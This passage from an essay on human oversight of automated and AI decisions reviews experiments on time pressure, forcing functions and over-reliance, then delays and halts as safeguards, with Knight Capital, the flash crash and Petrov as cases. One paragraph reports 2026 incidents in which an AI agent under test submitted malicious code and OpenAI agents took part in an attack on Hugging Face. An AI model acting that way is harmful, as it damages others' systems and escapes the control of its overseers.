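| No advice | 25 | 61.8% | 61.9% |
| Same time for every case | 18 | 36.4% | 61.5% |
| Time assigned at random | 10 or 25 | 36.2% | 61.1% |
| Time based on confidence | 25 | 37.5% | 61.0% |
| Time based on confidence, with label | 25 | 43.8% | 61.9% |

The most informative comparison is between the first and fourth rows. Given 25 seconds on the same cases, people were right 62% of the time when they saw no advice and 37.5% of the time when they saw wrong advice. That was enough time to solve many of these cases, but it did not stop wrong advice from anchoring people's answers. Having 25 seconds instead of 18 raised the catch rate by only about one point.

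The label raised it by another six points. No group saw the label without the extra time, so the experiment can't show whether the label alone would have worked as well. The differences in overall accuracy between the groups with advice were too small to be reliable, and none of those groups was more accurate than the people who worked unaided.

The group with confidence-based times and no label agreed with 84% of the confident predictions, compared with 88% in the groups whose times did not depend on confidence. When a confident prediction was right, this group still answered wrongly 14% of the time. The lower agreement surprised Rastogi and colleagues, who had thought that people with only 10 seconds would mostly agree with confident predictions. They suspect that spending the long periods on the model's least confident predictions made the model look worse than it was. If so, a delay imposed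 by the interface can lower trust in the machine generally, much as a slow machine can.

### Working against the clock

Reviewers more often have too little time than too much. In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023) asked online participants to prescribe medicines to sick aliens by applying a list of rules to their symptoms. A simulated AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, a second-best one 20% and a wrong one 20%. Under time pressure, participants saw a 60-second clock for each alien. The clock turned red when the time was up, but they could carry on.

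In the first experiment, 159 people alternated between blocks with and without the clock. Those who saw the recommendation from the start took 39 seconds per alien with the clock and 48 without. They adopted 56% of the wrong or second-best recommendations with the clock and 51% without, a difference that could be due to chance. The comparison is less clear because people who had worked against the clock stayed fast in later blocks without it. If that also happens at work, time pressure could affect how people review even after it ends.

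Swaroop and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment, in which 316 people each worked for 20 minutes, either with or without time pressure. This time, over-reliance rose significantly under pressure among those who saw the recommendation from the start. The measure of over-reliance covers only wrong and second-best advice, so it can't be used to calculate f. In the first experiment, this group's accuracy fell only from 74% to 72% under pressure, with second-best medicines counted as half right. Hurried participants may also have accepted more of the good advice, which would have offset some of the harm.

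Swaroop and colleagues cite work by Cao and colleagues on people who answered first and then saw a machine's advice. Time pressure made them rely on the advice more in some cases and less in others, depending on the task and on when the pressure began.

Pressure can also come from a queue of work. In *Algorithm Reliance*, Snyder, Keppler and Leider (2025) varied the workload of participants who were recommending jokes, in some conditions with advice from a better or worse algorithm. People were more willing to use the advice when their workload was heavier or the algorithm was better. Compared with people who had no algorithm, those with the better one made better recommendations and those with the worse one made slightly worse recommendations. The University of Michigan's *Do algorithm technologies improve efficiency?*, which describes the same research with roughly 400 participants, reports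 that workers were reluctant to use the advice to decide quickly, so having an algorithm did not always make them faster.

That reluctance is ordinary human slowness, but people who take longer don't necessarily catch the machine's errors. In a study of clinical annotation (marking up medical notes) cited by Swaroop and colleagues, Levy and colleagues found that people spent longer on cases where the AI was wrong, yet were still less accurate on them than on cases where it was right. The annotators may have slowed down because they sensed something was wrong or just because the cases were hard, but the extra time wasn't enough to correct the errors.

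### Cognitive surrender

These experiments mostly used simple statistical models or simulated advice. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave participants a chatbot that they could consult as much as they liked or ignore. Participants answered seven puzzles of the bat-and-ball type, each with a tempting wrong answer. The chatbot ran on GPT-4o, a model from 2024, with hidden instructions that made it give either the correct answer or the tempting one, chosen at random, with a short explanation.

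In the first experiment, with 359 people in a laboratory, participants without the chatbot solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Participants with it solved 71.0% when it was set to answer correctly and 31.5% when it was set to answer wrongly. They opened the chat on just over half the puzzles, and when they did, they followed 93% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones.

Shaw and Nave call this cognitive surrender, in which a person adopts the machine's answer with little or no scrutiny. They distinguish it from cognitive offloading, in which someone hands part of a task to a tool but keeps thinking about it. The experiment recorded only answers, however, so it did not directly measure scrutiny. The chatbot's wrong answer was always the one that people tend to reach by themselves, so some of the 80% had probably made the mistake already. The fall from 45.8% to 31.5% is a better measure of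 the harm, because it compares people whom the researchers assigned at random.

Access to the chatbot also raised people's confidence from 65% to 77%, even though about half its answers were wrong. People who saw more wrong answers were not significantly less confident. Someone who feels sure has little reason to take longer, so people may not slow down when they need to.

The second experiment tested time pressure by giving about half of its 485 participants 30 seconds per puzzle and the rest no limit. On one puzzle without the chatbot, the limit cut accuracy from 46.9% to 32.6%. The third experiment had 450 participants and no time limit. Half of them earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned immediately after each puzzle whether they had been right.

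The results convert into the two review rates. The catch rate is the share of puzzles that people solved when the chatbot was set to be wrong, and the wrong-override rate is the share they failed when it was set to be right. The table covers people who used the chatbot at least twice. Its last column gives the break-even point, c/(c + f).

| Condition | Catch rate, c | Wrong-override rate, f | Review stops helping above |
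|---|---|---|---|
| Second experiment, 30-second limit | 12.1% | 28.7% | 30% |
| Second experiment, no limit | 20.4% | 20.0% | 50% |
| Third experiment, no reward or feedback | 26.8% | 22.8% | 54% |
| Third experiment, reward and feedback | 40.6% | 15.2% | 73% |

People without a time limit did better on both rates, so the extra time helped them tell good advice from bad and did not simply make them accept less advice. Some of the gap comes from the scoring, because Shaw and Nave counted a puzzle as wrong if time ran out. The 30-second limit also included the time participants spent talking with the chatbot.

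The time limit does not seem to have made people more deferential. Those who opened the chat followed wrong answers about as often with the limit (72.3%) as without it (74.6%), and they followed right answers less often (67.4%, down from 80.3%). The limit most harmed their ability to find a better answer. When Shaw and Nave pooled the three experiments, people who had consulted the chatbot and received a wrong answer rejected it and solved the puzzle 20% of the time. Under the time limit they did so only 6% of the time, and in another 14% of cases they rejected the chatbot's answer but gave a different wrong one.

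Yet people with no time limit still caught only a fifth of the errors, so lack of time can't have been the main obstacle. Reward and feedback raised participants' catch rate by 14 points and lowered the rate at which they wrongly overrode the chatbot by nearly 8. Friction needs to produce this kind of selective change. Shaw and Nave always gave reward and feedback together, so it is unclear which mattered more. Feedback also quickly showed participants that the chatbot was unreliable, whereas a reviewer at work may not learn for months, or ever, that an approved answer was wrong.

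When the chatbot was wrong, people who scored higher on a test of fluid intelligence or said they enjoyed hard thinking solved more puzzles, and those who trusted AI more solved fewer. People who trusted AI were also more likely to use the chatbot, so the table covers a somewhat trusting group.

The table also slightly understates how well they reviewed, because it includes puzzles on which they never opened the chat and so never saw the machine's answer. A more generous calculation for the rewarded group counts only the puzzles on which people opened the chat, and treats every rejection of a wrong answer as a correction. By that calculation, they corrected 42% of wrong answers and changed at most 8% of right ones to wrong ones, which moves the break-even point to about 84%. If those rates held with a machine that was right 90% of the time, review would still reduce accuracy to about 87%.

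## Interfaces that require thought before acceptance

Reviewers do not always use extra time to question a machine's answer, so some designers have tried to make them question it. A cognitive forcing function is a step in an interface that makes people think before they accept advice, for example by requiring them to give their own answer first. Designers have to add this step because ordinary human slowness does not provide it.

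### From the clinic to the screen

The idea comes from medicine, where a doctor who settles on a diagnosis too early may overlook evidence against it. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) describes two ways to prevent this. Medical schools can teach doctors about common biases in advance, or hospitals can add a step at the moment of decision, such as a checklist, a diagnostic time-out (a pause to reconsider before acting) or a requirement to rule out an alternative diagnosis. The paper cites studies in which such steps improved diagnosis more than teaching did.

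They also cite evidence that diagnostic errors very often come from bias and poor use of information rather than from a lack of knowledge. Norman and colleagues' finding that residents gained nothing from being careful is a reason to doubt this. If doctors' errors come mostly from a lack of knowledge, a forcing step can't help much.

Designers have adapted the idea to AI in several ways. The most common is to ask users for their own answer before showing them the AI's. A radiologist, for instance, records a reading of a scan before seeing the software's, and may then revise it. This is meant to prevent anchoring, and Buçinca and colleagues cite work by Green and Chen in which people made better decisions this way. Another design hides the advice behind a button, partly because people tend to resist unrequested advice that contradicts what they already think. An interface can also delay the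 advice in the hope that people will form their own view while they wait.

Other designs change what the reviewer sees or has to answer. A partial explanation gives some of the machine's reasoning and leaves the reviewer to work out the rest. An assumption question requires the reviewer to identify what the machine's output assumes. For example, someone checking an AI-written travel plan might notice that it assumes the traveller already has a visa.

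### Carbohydrates on a plate

Buçinca and colleagues tested three forcing designs on 199 people in the United States, recruited online. For each photograph of a meal, participants had to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and replace it with something low in carbohydrate but similar in flavour. Each choice had about ten options.

A simulated AI picked the right ingredient to remove in 75% of meals. In the rest, it overlooked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate, such as rice, and suggested replacing one that contained little, such as broccoli. Anyone who looked at the plate and knew a little about food had a chance of noticing the error.

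Some participants worked without AI. Others saw its suggestions and explanations immediately, and some of them also saw a warning when the AI was unsure. In the forcing designs, participants had to click a button to see the advice, answer before seeing it with the option to revise afterward, or wait 30 seconds while the screen showed a message that the AI was processing the image. Each person completed two blocks of 12 scored meals, with a different design in each, and the AI was wrong on three meals per block.

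| Result | No AI | Advice at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient removed, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient removed when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| AI's wrong ingredient removed | – | 64% | 48% |
| Both choices right, all meals | 17% | 35% | 33% |
| Both choices right when the AI was wrong | 18% | 3% | 9% |

For the choice of ingredient, forcing reduced over-reliance from 64% to 48% and raised the catch rate from 8% to 27%. People who had never seen the wrong advice got 49% of the same meals right, so forcing recovered a little less than half of the accuracy lost to that advice. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer answering first to waiting for the advice.

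Overall performance was no better with forcing than without it, partly because people also overrode more of the AI's correct advice. The AI was right on three quarters of the meals, so the table's figures for the choice of ingredient imply that the wrong-override rate, f, was about 28% when the advice came at once and 33% with forcing. That is a rise of about 5 points, while c rose by 19. When a machine is right 75% of the time, accuracy improves only if c rises more than three times as much as f. Here c rose almost four times as much, and accuracy went up by one point.

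The estimates of f are rough because they come from rounded and statistically adjusted averages. But if forcing had the same effect on people reviewing a machine that was right 90% of the time, it would lower accuracy by about two and a half percentage points.

Participants would also have done better by accepting every suggestion. The AI alone picked the right ingredient 75% of the time, but people who reviewed its advice did so 56 or 57% of the time.

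### Who benefits and who objects

Buçinca and colleagues used four questions to measure participants' need for cognition, or how much they enjoy demanding thought, and divided them in half by score. When the AI was wrong, interfaces that forced people to think first raised the share of fully correct decisions from 2% to 11% in the high-scoring half. In the other half the share rose from 3% to 6%, a difference that could be due to chance.

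The gains were more similar for the choice of ingredient alone, where the catch rate rose from 8% to 29% in the high group and from 9% to 26% in the low group. Buçinca and colleagues tested the effect in each group separately, which gives weaker evidence of a difference than comparing the gains directly. This experiment therefore doesn't firmly establish that forcing mainly helps keen thinkers, though the idea is plausible.

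Keen thinkers were no more sceptical than the others to begin with. When the AI's advice appeared immediately, they chose the wrong ingredient it suggested 77% of the time, compared with 50% for the others, who more often made a different mistake.

Buçinca and colleagues write in their summary that people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most, but the average ratings are less clear. On a five-point scale, trust was 3.72 with forcing and 3.91 without, and willingness to use the system often was 3.62 with forcing and 3.78 without. Neither difference was significant. Participants found the forcing designs more complex but no more difficult, and they rated working without AI as the hardest. The main evidence that people disliked the forcing designs is a correlation between liking and trusting a system less and doing better when its advice was wrong.

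Only the keen thinkers gave forcing significantly lower ratings for trust and preference, yet they seem to have gained the most from the extra step. An employer who surveyed staff about such a tool could easily remove it because of low ratings from the people it helps most.

### Questions about a machine's plan

Many AI systems now present a plan before they carry out a task, and the user is supposed to check it. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested forcing questions on such plans with 214 online participants and five writing tasks. Participants received a plan and a finished draft, both produced with GPT-4o. The researchers planted errors in three of the plans. The plan for analysing product reviews had a wrong step, the plan for tidying up meeting minutes lacked a necessary step, and the plan for summarising a news article included irrelevant steps.

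One group had to choose a step in the plan and identify an assumption behind it, from a list or in their own words. Another had to pick the most important step and consider what would happen if it failed or changed. A third group answered both kinds of question, and a fourth just clicked "Proceed". Everyone then wrote feedback on the AI's work. The researchers counted accepting a plan with a planted error as over-reliance.

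People who examined assumptions over-relied significantly less than people who answered "what if" questions. But neither group differed significantly from people who just clicked "Proceed", and asking both kinds of question did not significantly reduce over-reliance either. The experiment is therefore better evidence against "what if" questions than for assumption questions. The assumptions group rejected sound plans least often, though the differences could be due to chance, so there is no sign that the questions made people suspicious of everything.

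A second analysis casts doubt on the advantage of assumption questions. It adjusted for participants' thinking styles and experience with AI, and the order of the groups reversed, with estimated accuracy of 33% for assumption questions, 52% for no questions and 58% for "what if" questions. The order of the tasks also reversed, so that people appeared to do better on the plans with errors. Swapping the codes for right and wrong answers would produce both reversals, but Ghosh and colleagues do not mention such a mistake and describe the adjusted results as consistent with the main ones.

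Ghosh and colleagues also write that users found "what if" questions more helpful, even though assumption questions worked better, but the helpfulness ratings for the two did not differ significantly. In separate interviews with 12 people, six preferred the assumption questions and four the "what if" questions. Participants rated the combination as more helpful than either kind alone, although it had no clear effect on what they accepted.

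The interviews suggest how a forcing question can help. One participant had skimmed a draft and did not know where to start checking it. When asked about assumptions, they went back to a step in the plan and noticed that the AI had assumed access to information not in the source document. Other interviewees also returned to source documents they had barely looked at, whichever kind of question they were answering. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on manipulation in AI conversations, cites a similar result from data analysis, where users could verify and steer the AI's work better when the interface split it into editable subgoals and assumptions.

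### Physicians and a failing machine

The clearest contrary evidence comes from a randomised experiment reported in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026). Thirty physicians and 18 final-year medical students were asked to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. All read that the AI had been 96% accurate when its developers tested it, but in the experiment it was right on nine of the first ten recordings, six of the next ten, five of the third ten and none of the last ten. For the last ten, the researchers also paired each sound with a picture of a different recording, as an additional sign that something had gone wrong.

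Half the physicians saw the AI's classification before they heard the recording. The others classified the recording first, then saw the AI's answer and could change their own.

Answering first did not improve accuracy overall. In the last block, where the AI was always wrong and rejecting its answer meant giving the right one, physicians who answered first had a catch rate of 52%, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. The pattern of results across the four blocks differed significantly between the groups, but Schlicker and colleagues do not report a separate test of the last block. The averages and their spread in that block are consistent with answering first having any effect from a 27-point loss to a 2-point gain. It is therefore fairly clear that answering first gave no large benefit, but less clear that it did harm.

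The physicians' accuracy before they saw the advice stayed about the same throughout, and from the second block on it was higher than accuracy with the advice. Some physicians gave up a right answer after seeing the advice. The physicians' confidence in their first answers also fell, even though those answers were no worse. Only six of the 48 reported noticing that the AI had become less reliable, and the number rose to 18 when the researchers asked directly about changes in the system.

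Review did not help in the first block either. The AI was right 90% of the time, and the physicians' final answers 81%.

A real AI system would rarely fail so quickly or so completely, and physicians would normally know more about the patient than they could learn from a recording. But forcing has also failed on tasks that don't involve heart sounds. *AI Watchdog* cites an experiment with 373 participants on psychiatric assessments of the risk of violence, in which three forcing designs failed to reduce the bias that AI recommendations introduced. The designs failed particularly among people with a low need for cognition.

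### Whether the reviewer can recognise the error

When people answer first, they find out that they disagree with the machine, but not which of them is right. Suppose there are two possible answers, the machine is right with probability a, and the reviewer's first answer is right with probability h, independently of the machine. If they agree, the reviewer keeps the answer. If they disagree, the reviewer keeps a right first answer with probability s and a wrong one with probability t. The two review rates are then

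c = hs and f = (1 − h)t.

With these rates, review improves on the machine alone only if

s/t > a(1 − h) / ((1 − a)h).

If a reviewer is right 80% of the time and a machine is right 90% of the time, the right-hand side is 2.25, so the reviewer has to keep right answers at least 2.25 times as often as wrong ones. If the machine is right 98% of the time, the figure is more than 12. A reviewer who can't tell the two situations apart keeps right and wrong answers equally often, so s/t is 1, which is too low in both cases.

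Suppose a physician who is right 80% of the time believes that the AI is right 96% of the time. When they disagree, the physician should expect to be right only one time in seven, so giving way is reasonable. The physicians' mistake was to believe the 96%, and writing down an answer first did not correct it. They may have taken each new disagreement as more evidence that they were at fault, which would explain why their confidence fell while their accuracy did not.

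In the meal experiment, people who disagreed with the AI could check the photograph again, for example to see whether the AI had missed the rice. Someone assessing whether a psychiatric patient will become violent can't check this way, because the outcome hasn't happened yet. That is probably one reason forcing failed in the psychiatric experiment, though the experiments differ in many other ways.

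Reviewers also seem to decide for themselves whether thinking is worth the effort. *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (de Jong, 2026) describes an earlier study of partial explanations by de Jong and three colleagues. Participants engaged with the forcing step when they felt able to reason independently, and otherwise relied on the AI. The step had the least effect in the cases where people most needed help, and a better prompt will not change that if they do not know how to solve the problem.

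According to *AI Watchdog*, Vasconcelos and colleagues found in five studies with 731 participants that full explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem. *AI Watchdog* also cites an experiment in which showing people part of the AI's solution reduced their reliance on wrong answers, but showing them all of it worked better. If the purpose of forcing people to think were simply to make them work harder, the partial solution should have been more effective. A complete solution may be easier to check because it includes the faulty step.

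Jessica Hullman, in a post on the *Statistical Modeling* blog, raises a more general objection to research on forcing functions. She argues that if people make better decisions merely because somebody interrupts them, they probably weren't paying attention before. She accepts that an interruption may have a large effect compared with other remedies, but thinks the harder problem is people who reason deliberately while automatically following some belief. The physicians in Schlicker and colleagues' study fit that description. They believed the AI was very accurate, and they had made a diagnosis in every case, so inattention can't fully explain why they gave up right answers.

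Hullman also warns against crediting an explanation with an improvement that came from the interruption. Buçinca and colleagues' experiment can't rule out that possibility, because every participant who received advice also received an explanation. It is unclear whether forcing made people study the explanations or only made them look at the meal.

### What the extra step costs

Reviewers who must answer before seeing the machine's output have to do the whole task themselves. A radiologist who reads every scan before seeing the software's reading saves no time, and spends extra time comparing the two. The software's reading then serves as a second opinion, which can be worthwhile in medicine, but the usual commercial reason for buying such software is to save time.

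Over 1,000 decisions, the 30-second wait adds eight hours and 20 minutes. If it raised c by 19 points and f by 5, as the forcing designs did on average in the meal experiment, reviewers using a machine that is right 75% of the time would correct about 48 more errors and spoil about 38 more right answers. With a machine that is right 98% of the time, they would correct about four more errors and spoil 49 more right answers. Expert reviewers might spoil far fewer, but they would wait just as long.

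De Jong argues that steps requiring thought before acceptance will be hard to keep in workplaces that measure output. Employers usually buy AI to speed up decisions, and a competitor can sell the same tool without the delay. Experienced staff may also find it tedious, or even insulting, to answer questions meant for beginners. Most of the evidence comes from single sessions, and people who see the same prompt every day may learn to answer it without thinking.

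Such interfaces may have a longer-term benefit that these experiments do not measure. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that making physicians reach their own diagnosis could preserve their skill, and a hospital might accept slower work in return. De Jong is less sure, because people who reflect only when an interface prompts them may never learn to do it on their own.

Buçinca and colleagues propose forcing thought only where it is likely to help, which would reduce the burden on reviewers. Suppose a machine produces 1,000 outputs, of which 20 are wrong, and its confidence scores flag 50 doubtful cases that include 12 of the 20 errors. The machine is right in only 76% of the flagged cases, much as in the meal experiment. A 30-second wait on those cases alone would take 25 minutes in total. With the same changes in c and f, reviewers would correct about 2.3 more errors and spoil 1.9 more right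 answers, leaving accuracy roughly unchanged. But the other eight errors, which had high confidence scores, would reach the reviewer without any forcing step.

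## Delay as time to stop a fast system

Extra thinking time helps someone only if they have something relevant to think about, and a forcing step helps only if the reviewer can recognise the error. But a delay can help even when nobody thinks any harder. If a bank holds a payment overnight, the supplier may ring to say that the invoice was forged, or a colleague may cancel the payment in the morning. The benefit then depends on whether news can arrive, or somebody can step in, before the action takes effect.

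### When waiting pays

Suppose a system is about to do something that is wrong with probability q. Let r be the probability that a delay reveals the error in time for someone to cancel, and L the loss that cancelling avoids. The delay costs d every time, whether or not the act was wrong. Waiting saves qrL on average, so it pays if

qrL > d.

If one act in 100 is wrong, each error costs 1,000, and the delay reveals half the errors, then waiting is worth up to 5 per act. The table shows how that limit changes.

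| Situation | q | r | L | Highest delay cost worth paying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | 1% | 50% | 1,000 | 5 |
| Nobody looks during the delay | 1% | 0% | 1,000 | 0 |
| Machine makes a tenth as many errors | 0.1% | 50% | 1,000 | 0.5 |
| 90% of the loss is recoverable afterwards | 1% | 50% | 100 | 0.5 |

Most of the practical difficulty is in r. Information has to arrive, someone has to notice it, and that person needs the means to cancel. Even if the chances of these steps are 90%, 80% and 70% in turn, r is only about 50%. An approval that takes seconds, like the rapid approval of military targets, leaves little time for any of these steps.

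The condition also assumes that people cancel only wrong acts. If they cancel a share w of the right ones, at a loss of M each, waiting pays only if

qrL − (1 − q)wM > d.

This is the same test as for human review, with r replacing the catch rate and w replacing the wrong-override rate. If cancelling a right act in the starting example does as much harm as letting a wrong one through, cancelling just one right act in 200 would offset almost the whole gain of 5.

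A longer delay usually reveals more errors, but with diminishing returns. Suppose that news of an error takes ten minutes to arrive on average and is equally likely to arrive in any minute until it does, so that r = 1 − exp(−t/10) after t minutes. If q and L are as before and each minute of delay loses 0.2, the best delay is about 16 minutes, for a net gain of 4.8. An hour's delay would reveal nearly every error but produce a net loss of 2. If each minute loses 1 or more, it is better not to wait.

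Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, studied development that permanently changes a natural area. They showed that people should be more cautious about a choice they can't undo if they expect to learn more later than if they expect to learn nothing. Later economists call the extra value of keeping the choice open quasi-option value, and it is part of the benefit of delay.

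Suppose a dam would be worth 100 if the valley contains little of value, but would do net harm of 80 if the valley is precious. If both are equally likely, building now is worth 10 on average. If a survey will settle the question within a year, and waiting for it loses 5, then waiting is worth 45 on average, because the builders go ahead only in the good case. The condition gives the same answer, since q is 0.5, r is 1 and L is 80, and their product, 40, is much more than 5.

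The result depends on the dam being permanent, because people who wait can still build next year but can't get the valley back once they build. If they could remove the dam at no cost, they should build at once and remove it if the survey went badly. The result also depends on the survey, because a year's delay in which nobody studies the valley loses 5 and gains nothing. By the same reasoning, a company that uses AI should put its delays before acts that are hard to undo, such as sending money or deleting records, and needs them much less for a draft that somebody can correct tomorrow.

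### Wiener's objection

All this assumes that the machine waits. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Norbert Wiener (1960), the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), warned that people may lose effective control of their machines "by the very slowness of our human actions." A driver, for example, may not react to danger until the car has hit the wall. Wiener accepted that people can probably understand any machine they build eventually, but thought they might not do so before it finishes its task. Their criticism may then come long after it could have made a difference.

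Wiener's best-known illustration is the story of the sorcerer's apprentice, who enchants a broom to carry water and can't make it stop. If the boy had needed to look up the right spell in his master's library, he might have drowned before he found it. Another example is a bottle factory programmed for maximum output. The owner could go bankrupt from a stock of unsaleable bottles before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. The problem in the factory is that news about sales arrives too slowly to control the machine, not that anyone's reflexes are too slow.

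Wiener also compared such an operator to a patient with ataxia, whose muscles may be healthy but who can't stand up because the body sends no information about its position. An off switch is likewise not enough if the operator can't tell when to use it.

As with the clerk who releases payments, the effect of slowness depends on what happens by default. Suppose a machine keeps acting until somebody stops it, and a fault does h damage per second. A person who takes T seconds to respond then allows hT of damage, so each extra second of thought adds h.

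Wiener argued that if people can't interfere with a machine once it has started, they had better be sure beforehand that its purpose is the one they really want. He did not conclude that people should simply hurry, and he called it naive to assume that adopting new powers faster is always better. He objected to relying on slow people to intervene after the machine starts, which leaves room for a great deal of slowness before then.

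### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Knight Capital, an American stockbroker, lost more than $460 million on 1 August 2012 because of the kind of fault Wiener described. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) explained the fault in a settlement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight neither admitted nor denied the order's findings.

Knight had updated the software that sent customers' orders to the market, but a technician had failed to copy the new code to one of eight servers. That server still held an old program, which Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the update reused the setting that switched it on. The old program originally counted the shares it traded and stopped when an order was complete. Knight had moved the counting function in 2005 without retesting the program, so it no longer stopped. The server handled 212 customer orders and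 kept trading long after it had filled them. It made four million trades in about 45 minutes, and the eventual loss averaged over $10 million a minute.

Knight had time to prevent this. It began installing the new code on 27 July, five days before the failure, but had no written procedure requiring a second technician to check the work. On the day of the failure, an internal system began emailing staff about the error at 8:01 a.m., almost an hour and a half before the market opened, and sent 97 messages. Knight had not designed them as alerts, staff generally didn't read such messages, and nobody acted on them. Because nobody looked at the messages, r was zero.

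Once the market opened, the delay worked against Knight. Senior staff saw a large position building up but could not quickly tell where it came from. Their monitoring tool did not show the limits that applied, and its reports became inaccurate when trading was heavy. The technology team looked for the fault while the system was still trading. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which set off the old program on those servers too.

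More careful thought might have prevented that mistake, but the losses would have grown in the meantime. The team needed to disconnect the system first and work out the cause afterwards. The SEC notes that Knight had no procedure for halting the software and no clear guidance on when to disconnect it. Knight did have an automatic shutdown for certain strategies of one trading group, triggered when losses passed a limit. A similar control on the faulty system would not have depended on how quickly staff could think.

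Two incidents from 2026 involve AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision. In one, a human maintainer, who decides what goes into a shared software project, refused malicious code from an agent under test before the code could enter the project. In the other, OpenAI's agents took part in a July attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI identified their role about a week later, which was too late to stop the attack but could help to contain the agents and prevent another.

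### Pausing the whole market

A financial exchange can avoid Wiener's problem by halting all traders at once. During the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged and recovered within about half an hour. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues quote the official account in *The Flash Crash*. At 2:32 p.m. a large fund began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, whose value follows the S&P 500 share index. Its program aimed to keep its sales at 9% of recent trading volume, regardless of price. By 2:45, buy orders covered fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the number at the start of the day.

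At that point an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped trading in the contract for five seconds, though traders could still enter, change or cancel orders. The exchange then set a new price by auction, as it does each morning. According to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, selling pressure eased and buying interest rose during the pause, and prices soon began to recover.

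CME Group (2010), which owns the exchange, says the pause let traders supply the missing orders, which led to the recovery. The sequence of events fits that explanation but doesn't prove it. Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin, quoted in WatersTechnology's *(Still) Deconstructing the Flash Crash*, point out that nobody can rerun the day, because analysts don't have the specifications of the trading programs involved and can't reproduce what the human traders did.

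The pause also had limited reach. The fund's program kept selling until 2:51, by which time the market was rising. Some individual shares and funds kept falling after the E-mini had started to recover. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% above or below their 2:40 levels. FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports that members of an official advisory committee thought the five-second pause had worked well but doubted that five seconds would be enough after major news.

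If the pause did help, ordinary human slowness had little to do with it. Five seconds is barely enough time for a person to notice that trading has stopped. Engineers had chosen the pause's length and trigger in advance, and it held back fast programs as well as human traders. A trader who was merely slow that afternoon would have missed the chance to act while the programs kept trading.

Better evidence comes from *Effectiveness of Trading Pauses* (Kasahara and Yamada, 2026), a study of the 500 most valuable companies on the Tokyo Stock Exchange from 2014 to 2021. The exchange pauses trading in a share when its price is about to move too far, and most pauses happen at the morning opening. The exchange sets its limits in yen, so the same percentage change triggers a pause at some share prices and not at others. Kasahara and Yamada used this largely accidental difference to estimate the effect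 of the pauses, because pauses happen when prices are already unstable and simply comparing paused shares with others would be misleading.

They found that pauses made prices steadier afterwards and narrowed the gap between what buyers offered and sellers asked. The orders placed during the pauses show why. When a share was falling, traders used the time to send in new buy orders, which pushed the price back up. On 13 March 2020, for example, early orders for Toyota implied an opening price of 5,850 yen. The exchange delayed the opening by nine minutes while more orders came in, and trading began at 5,926 yen. The median pause lasted three minutes, and a pause could end as soon as enough opposing orders had arrived.

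The benefit was weaker for highly volatile shares that had recently fallen, particularly when the whole market was falling. This may be when people most want a pause to work. Kasahara and Yamada also describe a 2019 study of the American exchange Nasdaq, in which Hautsch and Horvath found that pauses helped traders settle on a price but left trading more volatile afterwards.

### Rushing to beat the delay

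People who expect a halt may hurry to trade before it comes. Economists call this the magnet effect, because the price seems drawn towards the level that triggers the halt. A trader who fears being unable to sell for the rest of the day has a reason to sell now, which pushes the price down and makes the halt more likely. In *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024) built a mathematical model of market-wide halts in which volatility and trading rise sharply as the price nears the threshold. Their analysis of market data supported the model's predictions.

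China's experience also suggests that a halt can backfire. Its stock exchanges introduced market-wide halts in January 2016 and used them on the 4th and the 7th. In *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China*, Wang, Kim and colleagues (2025) found that the halts failed to stabilise the market, delayed price adjustment and contributed to volatility and speculation.

The American evidence from March 2020, when the market halted four times early in the pandemic, is mixed. The MIT Golub Center for Finance and Policy observed that price falls were large and seemed to accelerate towards the threshold, but cautioned that it was hard to know what would have happened without a halt. Researchers at the World Federation of Exchanges, the exchanges' trade body, found that traders tended to hold back just before the halts, which counts against a magnet effect, and that selling pressure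 eased afterwards. Exchanges have an interest in that conclusion, but the study used detailed trading data. The acceleration that the Golub Center observed could also just mean that bad news was arriving quickly.

The chance that an act is wrong, q, is fixed in the condition for waiting, but it can rise if people rush to act before a delay begins. For example, if a company announced a two-day review of all AI-written software starting on Monday, its programmers could release unchecked code the Friday before.

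### Petrov and Überlingen

The most famous case of a person rejecting a machine's alarm occurred on 26 September 1983, when a Soviet satellite system reported the launch of an American missile, and then four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, who was on duty at the early-warning centre, told his superiors that it was a false alarm. The satellites had apparently mistaken sunlight reflected from clouds for missile launches.

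Petrov said in later interviews that he had expected a real American attack to involve far more than five missiles. He also did not fully trust the system, which he knew was new, and he had no confirmation from ground radar. A few minutes of delay gave him time to weigh these reasons, but an officer without that knowledge could have spent the same minutes preparing to report an attack. Petrov decided before he could be certain, and later put his confidence at about 50%. The physicians who gave up correct diagnoses of heart sounds had more reason to trust their AI, because they had read that it was 96% accurate.

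It is also unclear how much depended on Petrov. His report would have gone through other people before any decision to launch, and they might have doubted the alarm too.

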